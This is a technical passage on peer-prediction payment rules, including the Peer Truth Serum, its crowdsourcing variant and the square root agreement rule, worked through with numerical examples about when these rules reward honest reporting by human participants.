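Faltings, Li and Jurca call the self-predicting condition the "rational update property". They argue that if it fails, people do not believe they are measuring the same thing, so there is no point in comparing their reports. But with three answers, the condition can fail even for people who judge the same thing and reason perfectly.

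Suppose there are two equally common kinds of restaurant, and diners rate their meals "good", "excellent" or "poor":

| | "good" | "excellent" | "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals at better restaurants | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Meals at worse restaurants | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average, used as R | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reward for a match | 2.5 | 10 | 2 |

A diner who had a good meal puts the chance that she is in a better restaurant at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. She therefore thinks the peer had a good meal with probability 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.425 and an excellent one with probability 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125. If the peer is honest, her expected rewards are

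- 0.425 / 0.4 = 1.06 for "good"
- 0.125 / 0.1 = 1.25 for "excellent"
- 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.90 for "poor".

She does best by calling her good meal excellent. Good meals are positively correlated, since the factor for "good" is above 1. But a good meal is evidence of a better restaurant, and only better restaurants serve excellent meals, so the probability of "excellent" rises by a larger factor. The condition may fail whenever a moderate answer is evidence for a rarer, more extreme one, as it may be on a scale of one to five stars.

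The exaggeration also spreads. Diners who had excellent or poor meals would be honest if everyone else were. But once those with good meals say "excellent", a diner who had a poor meal expects the peer to say "excellent" with probability 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. Her expected reward is then 0.42 / 0.1 = 4.2 for saying "excellent" and 1.16 for answering honestly, so she says "excellent" too, and every meal is reported as "excellent".

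Different weights can prevent this. If the requester uses 0.39 for "good", 0.13 for "excellent" and 0.48 for "poor", a match on "excellent" pays 7.7 instead of 10. A diner who had a good meal then expects 1.09 for saying "good" and 0.96 for saying "excellent", and honesty also remains best after the other two experiences. Diners who give the same answer regardless of their meal no longer all earn the same amount, since always saying "poor" now earns 1.04 and always saying "excellent" earns 0.77. Radanovic and Faltings prove that such weights always exist if people share one model of the types, every type can produce every answer, and different signals lead to different beliefs. The weights exist in this example even though it breaks the second condition, because worse restaurants never serve excellent meals. But to calculate them, the requester would have to know what diners believe.

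### How wrong the published frequencies can be

A requester who can't check answers may not know their true frequencies either. With two answers, it is easy to work out which values of R still support honesty. After seeing "no", a customer prefers to say so if

0.459 / R(no) > 0.541 / (1 − R(no)),

which holds when R(no) is below 0.459. After seeing "yes", she prefers honesty when R(no) is above 0.205. These limits are simply her two posterior beliefs that the peer saw "no". Honesty is an equilibrium when the published frequency lies between them.

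Output agreement corresponds to R(no) = 0.5, because it gives both answers the same weight. This value is outside the range for the handyman's customers but within the plumber's clients' range of 0.13 to 0.61.

People do not even need to share a prior for this. Frongillo and Witkowski show that for any fixed R, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when

Pr(peer x | I saw x) / R(x) > Pr(peer y | I saw x) / R(y)

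for every person, every signal x and every other answer y. One customer may think late arrivals common and another may think them rare, as long as R(no) lies between the two posteriors of each.

For questions with any number of answers, Faltings and colleagues give a simple bound on the error. Suppose each R(x) is within a fraction r of the prior, so that it lies between (1 − r) and (1 + r) times Pr(peer x). In the worst case, the requester has overstated the frequency of the honest answer and understated that of the false one. Honesty then earns its usual factor divided by 1 + r, and the lie earns its factor divided by 1 − r. Let d be the smallest proportional gap between the two factors:

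1 + d = the smallest value of [Pr(peer x | I saw x) / Pr(peer x)] ÷ [Pr(peer y | I saw x) / Pr(peer y)]

over all signals x and all other answers y. Honesty is still best if (1 + r) / (1 − r) < 1 + d. Multiplying out gives 1 + r < 1 + d − r − rd, and therefore

r < d / (2 + d).

In the handyman example, the gap is smaller after "yes", where 1.096 / 0.746 = 1.469, so d is 0.469 and the tolerance is 0.469 / 2.469, or 19%. Any published frequency of "no" between about 22% and 33% is therefore safe. The exact safe range is wider, from 20.5% to 45.9%, because the general bound allows for both frequencies being wrong by the full 19%. With only two answers, a 19% error in the rarer answer's frequency changes the other's by only 7%.

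### Lies that correct the published frequencies

If R is further off than this, some people will lie, but not in an arbitrary direction. The expected reward for reporting y after seeing x is the product of two ratios:

[Pr(peer y | I saw x) / Pr(peer y)] × [Pr(peer y) / R(y)]

The first ratio is the factor by which the signal changed the probability of y, and under the self-predicting condition it is largest for the honest answer. The second measures how far the published frequency of y falls below what people expected before the task. A dishonest answer can therefore earn a higher reward than the honest one only if it is more under-represented in R.

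Faltings, Li and Jurca give an example with three pollution levels. Before measuring, sensor owners think the level is low with probability 0.2, medium with probability 0.6 and high with probability 0.2. After a low or high reading, they give that level a probability of 0.6 and medium 0.3. After a medium reading, they give medium a probability of 0.8. The published map is badly wrong and shows 0.5 for low, 0.1 for medium and 0.4 for high. If the others are honest, the owners expect these rewards:

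| Sensor reading | Reports low | Reports medium | Reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Everyone reports "medium", and these reports move the map towards what the owners believe. Jurca and Faltings call this *helpful reporting*. People report honestly when R is close to their prior, and when they lie, they never give an answer that R already overstates. This can be an equilibrium because someone who lied by giving an overstated answer would match nobody if no one else lied that way.

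During this phase of helpful lies, however, the requester pays the highest rewards for reports that contain no observations. All owners who report "medium" match one another and earn 1/0.1 = 10 each, far more than honest reporting would normally pay, without needing to switch on their sensors. If R understates several answers, people also have to guess which of them the others will choose, because it is an equilibrium for everyone to report any one of them.

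### Whether the frequencies converge to the truth

Jurca and Faltings argue that the published result nevertheless converges to the true one, because people learn from it. Helpful lies bring R close to the common prior within a finite number of rounds, and people then report honestly. The honest reports change what later participants believe, so R may again be too far from their beliefs. More helpful lies then bring it back.

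The recession poll shows how slow this can be. Suppose the published share of "yes" starts at 50%, as if one person had already given each answer. Participants expect either 60% or 70%, depending on their own opinion, so the first says "yes" whatever she thinks. The share rises to 67%, between the two beliefs, and the second participant answers honestly. If she says "yes", the share rises to 75%. Later participants learn from her answer and expect 64% or 73%. Because 75% is above both, the third participant says "no" whatever she thinks. The share falls to 60%, below both, so the fourth says "yes". Only one of these four reports gives the requester any information about the economy. Jurca and Faltings (2011) acknowledge that such a poll converges more slowly than one in which everyone tells the truth.

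Faltings and colleagues prove convergence without this learning by assuming that people have *informed priors*. For every answer, what people believe before the task must lie on the same side of R as the truth. For example, residents who see smoke from a fire know that the pollution map is now too optimistic. With informed priors, nobody falsely gives an answer whose published frequency is already above its true one. Only people who saw that answer report it, so its published frequency falls towards the truth. Since the frequencies sum to 1, the others can't stay too low either.

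This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the published frequency of "no" for a new handyman is 48%, and he is often late, so the true figure is 50%. His customers can't know this in advance and expect 27.5%. Because 48% is above the upper limit of 45.9%, they all say "yes", which moves the published figure further from 50%. If they keep learning, the damage is temporary, because they become honest once the figure falls below 45.9% and then find out that he is often late.

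Convergence also weakens the incentive to make an effort. If people treat their experience as one more entry in a tally, with a prior equivalent to n observations and N possible answers, an honest person earns (N − 1)/(n + 1) more than a guesser on average. For the earlier tally of five observations, that is 2/6, or 0.33. With 500 observations it is 0.004, so the requester would have to multiply the rewards by about 250 to cover a dollar's worth of effort. Jurca and Faltings (2011) suggest lowering rewards as reports accumulate, since each one adds less information, but answering the question takes as much effort as before. The problem does not arise when two people observe the same changing thing, such as today's pollution on one street, because each observation is still strong evidence about the other.

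### What no payment rule can achieve

Any payment rule based only on people's answers needs assumptions about their beliefs. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2011 that if the requester does not know people's prior, no such rule can make honesty strictly best in every case. Suppose Anna's prior is equivalent to having seen two "yes" and three "no" answers, and she now sees a "yes". Boris starts with three "yes" and two "no", and sees a "no". Both end up with three of each and have identical beliefs about the peer. Each report therefore has the same expected reward for Anna as for Boris, so the same report is best for both, and one of them has to lie to give it. A requester can avoid this problem by asking for more than the answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum, for example, also asks people to predict what others will say.

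Faltings and colleagues extend this to rules that only need to converge to the truth. They assume that people follow consistent strategies, without randomising, and that payments change smoothly with R. Any rule that converges must then make people honest when R is close to their prior, and by the uniqueness argument it must have the form of PTS. The table shows what is possible when people differ in how strongly they react to their signals:

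| Prior belief | Self-dominating beliefs | Self-predicting beliefs | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to R | Honest (output agreement) | Honest (PTS) | No rule converges |
| Informed | Honest (output agreement) | Converges (PTS) | No rule converges |
| Any | Honest (output agreement) | No rule converges | No rule converges |

The last column follows from the sign of C. If the self-predicting condition holds after x but fails after y, honesty after x requires C to be positive, and honesty after y requires it to be negative. In the bottom row, people with self-predicting beliefs cannot tell whether R or their own prior is closer to the truth, so reports that correct R in one case worsen it in the other.

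With three or more answers, people must also share a prior. Otherwise, lies can keep moving reports in one direction even if everyone's prior is informed. Faltings and colleagues construct a case in which people who saw y report x whenever R overstates y, and people who saw z report y whenever R understates y. The frequency of y stays about right, but x permanently gains reports and z loses them. This cannot happen with two answers, where informed priors and positive correlation are enough for convergence even if people's priors differ.

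Radanovic and Faltings ask how many dishonest answers a requester must accept if it does not know which weights to use. Their method, AdaPTS, tries different weights on successive groups of people and measures how often members of each group disagree. If the weight on "no" is far too high or too low, nearly everyone gives the same answer. At weights in between, people answer honestly and disagree more. A standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options then uses the most promising weights more and more often, while still testing the others occasionally.

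In the equilibrium that Radanovic and Faltings analyse, the number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants, so their share of all reports tends to zero. Going from a thousand participants to a million roughly doubles the number of dishonest reports. They also prove that no rule with equally limited knowledge can make this number grow more slowly. But the method works only if people switch between honesty and a common answer more or less together. If only some of them switch, a group can disagree a lot without being honest, and Radanovic and Faltings propose a more complicated measure for that case. They leave protection against collusion to future work.

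## Measuring popularity from the reports themselves

Fixed weights make honesty worthwhile for a customer whose peers are honest, but customers can still earn more by coordinating on one answer. The handyman's customers earn an average of 1.25 each if all are honest, 1.38 if all say "yes", and 3.64 if all say "no".

Publishing new frequencies after every round would not help. The rarer of two answers always has a frequency of at most one half, so a group only has to look up which answer is currently rarer and agree on it for each member to earn at least 2.

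A match on "no" still pays 3.64 when every customer says "no". Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, solve this problem by measuring R from the same reports that the requester is paying for. They call their rule the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing (PTSC).

### How PTSC works

The requester needs a batch of similar tasks, with at least two people working on each. For instance, 100 workers might each label 50 out of 1,000 sentences, so that every sentence receives five labels. On the handyman platform, each handyman is a task. To pay a worker for reporting x on a task, the requester

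1. counts how often each answer occurs among all the reports in the batch except hers, which gives R
2. picks a peer who did the same task
3. pays her 1/R(x) − 1 if the peer also reported x, and −1 otherwise.

As with PTS, the requester can multiply these payments by any positive constant, or add 1 to each so that nobody pays for a mismatch. If a task has several peers, the requester can average the payment over them. The payment is then the share of x on this task divided by its share in the whole batch, minus 1. If 60% of a handyman's other customers say "no", compared with 27.5% on the whole platform, a "no" about him earns 0.6/0.275 − 1 = 1.18. Radanovic and colleagues describe this as rewarding answers that are "surprisingly common".

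If all customers say "no", R(no) is 1 and a match pays 1/1 − 1 = 0, so coordination on a single answer earns nothing. The same is true of guessing. If a customer chooses her answer without regard to the handyman, the peer's report is no more likely to match it than any other report in the batch. She therefore matches with probability R(x), and her expected reward is

R(x) × (1/R(x) − 1) + (1 − R(x)) × (−1) = 0.

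If everyone is honest and the batch is large, R(x) is close to Pr(x), the probability that a customer sees x. A customer who saw x then expects Pr(peer x | I saw x) / Pr(x) − 1. To find what honesty earns on average, we weight this by Pr(x) and add up over the answers. Pr(x) cancels, which leaves

the sum over all x of Pr(peer x | I saw x), minus 1.

For the handyman's customers this is 0.795 + 0.459 − 1 = 0.254. The effort margin is the same as under PTS with the right weights, but giving a common answer now pays less than answering honestly.

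Everyone saying "no" is still an equilibrium, because the only customer to say "yes" would match nobody and lose 1. But if even a careless report takes a little time, Radanovic and colleagues expect people to stay away when they think they will earn zero.

Workers also don't need to know R or agree on it. Each expects R to equal her own prior, which is her estimate of what people report on other tasks. This solves the problem of Anna and Boris, one of whom had to lie under any rule based on a single question. Anna, who saw a "yes", expects 40% "yes" answers in the rest of the batch and 50% on this task. Boris, who saw a "no", expects 60% "yes" answers in the rest of the batch and also 50% on this task. Anna therefore expects a reward of 0.5/0.4 − 1 = 0.25 for saying "yes", and Boris expects the same for saying "no". Each would expect to lose by lying.

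### A batch of forty reports

Radanovic and colleagues illustrate the rule with ten tasks and four possible answers, a, b, c and d. Four different workers do each task. The table groups their 40 reports by the correct answer, which the requester doesn't know.

| Correct answer | Tasks | Reports of a | Reports of b | Reports of c | Reports of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
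| b | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| R | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Now another worker does one of the tasks and finds the answer a. She can't see the other reports, but suppose her beliefs about the peer happen to match the first row, so that she expects a with probability 0.75, b and c with 0.1 each, and d with 0.05. Her expected rewards are

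- 0.75/0.5 − 1 = 0.5 for a
- 0.1/0.3 − 1 = −0.67 for b
- 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0 for c
- 0.05/0.1 − 1 = −0.5 for d.

Suppose the workers instead agree to merge answers, so that anyone who finds a or d reports a, and anyone who finds b or c reports b. The worker who found a now matches more often, with probability 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8. But R(a) has also risen, to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so her expected reward falls to 0.8/0.6 − 1 = 0.33. If the other workers' beliefs match their own rows, they lose even more:

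| Answer found | Expected reward if all are honest | Expected reward if all merge |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| b | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| c | 4.00 | 0.88 |
| d | 6.50 | 0.67 |

### Why no shared code pays more than honesty

Merging answers is one example of a code that tells workers what to report after each signal. Radanovic and colleagues prove that under the self-predicting condition no such code can pay more than honesty if the batch is large. Let q(y|z) be the share of workers who report y after seeing z. Workers may follow different codes, because the requester picks peers at random and only the average matters. A worker who saw x and reports y then expects

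[sum over z of q(y|z) × Pr(peer z | I saw x)] / [sum over z of q(y|z) × Pr(z)] − 1.

The fraction is an average of the factors Pr(peer z | I saw x) / Pr(z), each weighted by the share of y reports that come from people who saw z. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, and under the self-predicting condition the largest factor is the one for x. So the worker can't expect more than Pr(peer x | I saw x) / Pr(x) − 1, which is what she earns when everyone is honest. In the merger above, the factors for a and d are 1.5 and 0.5. Five sixths of the merged reports come from people who found a, so the average is 5/6 × 1.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 1.33.

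A code can pay as much as honesty only if it gives each signal its own report. For example, all customers could say "yes" for a late handyman and "no" for a punctual one. R(yes) would then be 0.275 instead of 0.725, the other probabilities would swap in the same way, and each customer would still earn 0.254. The platform would conclude that its handymen are late 72.5% of the time.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a large class of rules that do not use the prior cannot rule out such ties. For example, a second platform's handymen might be late as often as the first's are punctual. Swapped reports from either platform would then look exactly like honest reports from the other, so the rule would pay the same for both. Honesty cannot pay more than swapping on both platforms, because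 honest customers would then have to earn more on each platform than on the other. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such swaps unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. Under PTSC, workers would also gain nothing by coordinating.

Honesty is still an equilibrium only if the self-predicting condition holds. Under PTSC, the diner who had a good meal expects 0.25 for calling it "excellent" and 0.06 for calling it "good", so she exaggerates as before. But the exaggeration no longer spreads to diners who had poor meals. Once all the good meals are reported as "excellent", R(excellent) rises to 0.5, and a match on it pays 1 instead of the 9 it would pay at the old frequency. A diner who had a poor meal then expects −0.16 for saying "excellent" and 0.16 for saying "poor", so she tells the truth. The requester can't distinguish good meals from excellent ones but still learns which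 were poor.

### Small batches

In a small batch, a rare answer may be missing from the other reports, and a single task with many workers can distort the count. Radanovic and colleagues propose a robust version of PTSC for such batches. The requester takes one report from each of n tasks and measures R from these n reports. For the task that the worker did, the requester uses the peer's report. If the worker's answer isn't among the n reports, she earns 0; otherwise the payments are as before.

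Let Q(y) be the share of y among reports on other tasks, and Q(y|x) the probability that the peer reports y when the worker saw x. If she reports y, her expected reward is

[Q(y|x) / Q(y) − 1] × [1 − (1 − Q(y))^(n−1)].

The second bracket is the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 tasks supplies a y. To derive the formula, let k be the number of those tasks that do. If the peer matches, R(y) is (k + 1)/n and the worker earns n/(k + 1) − 1. If not, she loses 1 when k is at least 1 and earns 0 when k is 0. Since k is binomial, the average of n/(k + 1) is [1 − (1 − Q(y))^n] / Q(y). Combining the cases gives the formula.

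Someone who ignores the task has Q(y|x) = Q(y), so she earns exactly zero on average, whatever the batch size. Honest handyman customers earn 0.101 with two tasks and 0.244 with ten, which is almost as much as in a large batch.

With two tasks, the second bracket is Q(y), and the expected reward becomes Q(y|x) − Q(y). Radanovic and colleagues show that the rule is then equivalent to one that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). That rule subtracts agreement between reports on different tasks. Two tasks are enough for a yes-or-no question, because a signal that makes one answer more likely makes the other less likely.

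With more answers, a small batch can make it profitable to merge two that resemble each other. Suppose people measure temperatures, and 25 and 26 degrees each have a prior probability of 0.1. Someone who measures 26 gives that value a probability of 0.5 and gives 25 a probability of 0.3, and someone who measures 25 does the reverse. If everyone reports "25" for both, R(25) doubles to 0.2 and each of them matches with probability 0.8. The formula gives these expected rewards:

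| Tasks in the batch | Honest | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 2.60 |
| 30 | 3.81 | 3.00 |
| Very many | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Merging lowers the first bracket of the formula but raises the second, because the merged answer is less likely to be missing from the batch. In a large batch, hardly any answers are missing, so this advantage disappears.

How many tasks are enough depends on how rare the rarest answer is and how easily people confuse it with others. Radanovic and colleagues measure confusion by how much the probability of another answer rises, relative to the rise for the answer that the worker saw. In the example, a reading of 26 raises the probability of 26 by 400% and that of 25 by 200%, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio close to 1 means that the self-predicting condition barely holds. The table shows the highest ratio at which honesty is sure to be the best-paid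 strategy:

| Tasks in the batch | Rarest answer 5% | Rarest answer 10% | Rarest answer 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

A requester can estimate both quantities from the reports, adding tasks until the batch is large enough. The estimates must not overstate how common the rarest answer is or understate how alike the answers are.

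### How a minority of honest workers changes the others' incentives

A worker has no reason to look at the tasks if nobody else does, but a few honest workers can be enough to give her one. In the forty-report example, suppose only 10% of workers are honest and the rest pick answers at random, choosing answer a 30% of the time. A worker who finds a then expects the peer to report it with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.345, while R(a) is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32. Her expected reward for honesty is 0.345/0.32 − 1, or about 0.08. This is much less than the 0.5 she would expect if everyone were honest, but guessing still earns zero on average, so a large enough multiplier on the reward makes the work worthwhile.

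To make it best for everyone to work whenever at least a share s of workers is honest, it is enough to multiply the rewards by more than

(extra cost of working) / (s × average of [Pr(peer x | I saw x) − Pr(x)]).

For the handyman's customers, the average in the denominator is 0.101. If remembering properly takes a dollar's worth of effort and 10% of customers are honest, a multiplier of about 99 is enough, whatever the others say and however many tasks the batch contains.

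In a large batch, the multiplier can often be much smaller. If the other 90% toss a coin, honesty earns 0.020 on average, so a multiplier of 50 is enough. If they always say "yes", honesty earns 0.189 on average, so a multiplier of about 5.3 is enough. In that case, all the "no" reports come from honest customers, so a customer who was kept waiting has the same expected reward as if everyone were honest.

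Under the flat reward, honesty became unprofitable for the plumber's dissatisfied clients once about 18% of clients were careless, no matter how much a match paid. PTSC can tolerate far more careless clients, even a majority. But the requester needs a reasonable estimate of how many people will be honest and has no way to check it, and no multiplier helps if nobody is honest.

### Coordinating on a visible feature

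The proof that honesty pays best assumes that workers can distinguish tasks only by the signals the requester wants. Radanovic and colleagues warn that if tasks differ in other visible ways, workers can use those differences to earn more than honest workers.

Suppose half of the handymen have surnames from A to M, and customers say "yes" about these and "no" about the rest. Their answers always match and R is 0.5 for both answers, so every customer earns 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 without remembering anything. Honest customers earn 0.254. The surname scheme is also an equilibrium, since anyone who deviates matches nobody and loses 1.

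The split doesn't have to be equal. If customers say "no" only about the 10% of handymen whose surnames begin with certain letters, a "no" earns 9 and a "yes" earns 0.11, which again averages 1. In general, honest workers earn on average the sum of the probabilities Pr(peer x | I saw x) over all possible answers x, minus 1. If workers instead base their answers on a shared feature, each of these probabilities becomes 1, so with N possible answers they earn N − 1, the most that PTSC can pay on average in a large batch.

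Some of these schemes are easy to prevent. If all workers receive the tasks in the same order, they can agree to say "yes" to the odd-numbered ones. Giving each worker the tasks in a different random order prevents this, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* relies on random order for this reason. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) also assigns tasks at random, partly to prevent collusion based on shared task numbers. But shuffling does not hide a task's content, such as the handyman's name.

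The requester could instead measure R separately for each visible group. If workers report "yes" for every handyman with a surname from A to M, R(yes) is 1 within that group and they earn nothing. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) allows for several types of task, each with its own pattern of answers, but assumes that workers know only a task's type and their own signal. If the requester groups handymen by surname, workers could still use a scheme based on postcodes. Dividing the batch by every visible feature would leave too few tasks in each group.

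Later work has also relaxed the assumption that a report on one task depends only on the signal for that task. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, note that people taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter five times in a row. They show that strategies that link tasks in this way can pay more than honesty under an existing multi-task rule, and they restore the incentive to be honest by shuffling each worker's tasks separately and changing which reports the requester compares. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) also allows reports to depend on a worker's signals from all tasks, whereas *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) still assumes that workers treat every task separately and in the same way. All three papers assume that workers get only one signal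 per task. Zhang and Schoenebeck stress that this excludes "cheap signals", which a worker can notice without doing the task.

### Cheap signals

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that low-effort signals are nearly always available. A student grading an essay can see its length and grammatical errors at a glance, and a restaurant reviewer can judge the decor without eating. Workers could even use a signal unrelated to quality, by running each task's description through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a random-looking number. They would all get the same number for the same task.

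They prove that no payment rule can guarantee that honest work pays best if it uses only the reports and must work without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Suppose workers can observe one signal that takes effort and another that takes none, and both follow the same statistical pattern, with the same frequencies and the same chance that two workers agree. Honest reports of the two signals are then statistically identical, so the rule pays the same for both. If workers all report the effortless signal, they earn the same pay for less work and are all better off. For example, if clean uniforms followed the same pattern as punctuality, customers who all reported on the uniform would also earn 0.254 each.

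This result compares the payments in different equilibria but does not show that workers will find the better-paid one. People would have to plan together to use a hash function, and customers who never meet are unlikely to do that. Graders in a hurry, though, may turn to grammar or length without any plan. In a later summary of their work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao and colleagues concede that a large class may not settle on one superficial feature, but they argue that students who each combine several features could still arrive at similar grades.

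Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept that the effect on earlier rules is "devastating", and give an example with numbers. Half of all essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Good essays are well written 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, while length is unrelated to either. Graders who read for quality approve of 70% of good essays and 30% of bad ones. Graders who check only the writing approve of 90% of well-written essays and 10% of badly written ones, and nobody makes mistakes about length. From these figures we can work out what PTSC would pay:

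| What all graders report | Chance that two graders agree | Average PTSC reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Writing | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Length | 1 | 1 |

Graders earn the least for the information the teacher wants, because they disagree about it the most. In this example, a grader can earn more by switching to a signal that takes less effort to get, even if all the others report quality honestly. A grader who finds an essay well written expects her peer to approve of it with probability 0.596, compared with 0.58 for a grader who has judged its quality. So she earns 0.19 on average by checking only the writing and 0.16 by reading properly. Honest grading is therefore not an equilibrium, and no multiplier can make it one.

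### Spot checks and rewards for deeper information

Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. For unchecked reports, the teacher can either use a peer-prediction rule or pay everyone a constant amount. They expected the peer rule to reduce the number of checks needed, but it did not for any suitable rule they knew of, including an early form of PTS. Constant pay can make honesty the best choice whatever others do, with no more checks than a peer rule needs to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

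To see why, consider only quality and length in the essay example. Suppose that reading properly takes $1 worth of effort, and that a checked grader earns $20 more on average if she has read the essay. If the teacher pays a constant amount for unchecked reports, honesty is worthwhile when the teacher checks more than 5% of reports. If the teacher instead uses PTSC for unchecked reports, the multiplier has to be 6.25 to cover the effort. Without a check, honest graders then earn $1 each, and graders who all report length earn $6.25 each. The checks have to make up this $5.25 difference as well as the $1 of effort, so the teacher has to check about 25% of reports before honesty pays more.

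This comparison sets a high standard for the peer rule. A teacher who only needs honesty to be one of several equilibria may need no checks, provided that signals that take little effort to get don't break that equilibrium. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) makes a comparison that is more favourable to peer rules. It rates each rule by the share of answers that would have to be spot-checked to do as well. It assumes an equilibrium where everyone makes the same effort, which leaves open whether an equilibrium with less effort pays more. Spot checks are also impossible for many questions, such as those about the handyman's visit, which no teaching assistant was there to see.

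Kong and Schoenebeck try to avoid the need for checks by paying only for what a worker's report adds to the signals that take little effort to get. They assume that people who know more also know what people who know less believe. For example, someone who knows that Maine is the American state closest to Africa also knows that most people will say Florida. Likewise, a careful grader can tell what grade a hasty one would give. Graders report their own opinion and may also report the grades they would give for length or writing alone.

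The teacher then pays for the mutual information between two graders' opinions of quality, given the essay's writing and length. *Mutual information* measures how much one person's report reveals about another's, and is zero if the two are unrelated. This is similar to using PTSC separately for each group of essays that look alike. If the teacher could sort the essays perfectly by writing and length, graders who reported either feature would earn nothing, because it would no longer help them predict what a peer says about a particular essay. Graders who reported quality would still earn 0.11, down from 0.16 because part of their agreement came from good essays being better written.

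Kong and Schoenebeck offer two versions. One works for small batches but requires the teacher to know in advance which signals are low-effort and which are valuable. The other infers this from a large number of tasks. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) adapts the approach to reviews of research papers. These rules require more knowledge or more data than PTSC, and longer reports. A teacher who lists the low-effort signals in advance must anticipate the ones students will use, because students can still earn money from any that are missing.

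## Other ways to correct for popularity

PTSC divides the reward for a match by how often people give that answer, but a diner who had a good meal still earns more by calling it excellent. The square root agreement rule instead divides by a measure of how often two people agree on the answer, so she earns the most by reporting honestly. Other rules subtract the agreement expected by chance.

### The square root agreement rule

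The rule comes from Kamble and colleagues, and Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2023) published it under this name in *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms*. To pay a customer, the platform

1. takes two reports about each handyman she did not rate
2. measures A(x), the share of these handymen for whom both reports are x
3. pays her 1/√A(x) if she and her peer both report x, and nothing otherwise.

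The square root of A(x) is the *popularity index* of x. If two customers' experiences were unrelated, they would both see x with probability Pr(x)², so the index would equal the answer frequency. When experiences are related, customers agree more often, so the index is higher. A customer's own reports never affect her index, and she needs to rate only one handyman.

If everyone is honest and the batch is large, the handyman's customers face these figures:

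| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Agreement frequency, A | 0.576 | 0.126 |
| Popularity index, √A | 0.759 | 0.355 |
| Reward for a match | 1.32 | 2.81 |
| Expected reward after seeing "yes" | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Expected reward after seeing "no" | 0.71 | 1.29 |

### Why honesty pays best

Let p(x) be the chance that a customer of a given handyman sees x. For "no", this is 0.05 if he is punctual and 0.50 if he is not. Two customers of the same handyman draw their experiences independently from the same distribution, so

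Pr(both saw x) = average of p(x)² over all handymen

Pr(I saw x and the peer saw y) = average of p(x) × p(y).

The proof rests on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the second quantity:

average of p(x) × p(y) ≤ √(average of p(x)²) × √(average of p(y)²).

To see why the inequality holds, let u be p(x) divided by its index, and let v be the same quantity for y. The squares of u and v both average 1. Since (u − v)² is never negative, 2uv is at most u² + v², so the average of uv is at most 1. Multiplying by the two indices gives the inequality.

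A customer who saw x and reports y expects

Pr(I saw x and the peer saw y) / (Pr(x) × √A(y)).

This is at most √A(x)/Pr(x) by the inequality, and that is what she expects for reporting x, so she cannot expect to earn more by lying. She can expect to earn as much by lying only if p(x) is the same multiple of p(y) for every handyman. Both answers then carry the same information about him, and the platform loses no information by merging them.

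Weighting each honest reward by Pr(x) and adding up gives the average for honesty, which is the sum of the popularity indices:

√0.57625 + √0.12625 = 0.759 + 0.355 = 1.114.

If everyone says "yes", everyone agrees about every handyman, so the index is 1 and each customer earns 1. If everyone says "yes" at random with probability r, the indices are r and 1 − r, which sum to 1, so each customer again earns 1 on average. Honest customers earn more than 1 on average whenever their experiences are related, up to √N with N possible answers. A customer who makes no effort while the others are honest earns at most 0.725/0.759 = 0.955 on average, so the effort margin is 0.16.

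The same inequality rules out profitable codes. Suppose everyone reports y with probability q(y|z) after seeing z. The index of y is then at most

the sum over z of q(y|z) × √A(z),

where A(z) is the agreement frequency under honesty. For each z, the probabilities q(y|z) sum to 1 over all reports y. Adding up the indices therefore gives at most the honest total. Only a code that gives every signal its own report, such as swapping "yes" and "no", earns as much.

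### The diner tells the truth

The rule also works for the restaurant ratings on which PTS fails:

| | "good" | "excellent" | "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Agreement frequency | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Popularity index | 0.412 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Expected reward after a good meal | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

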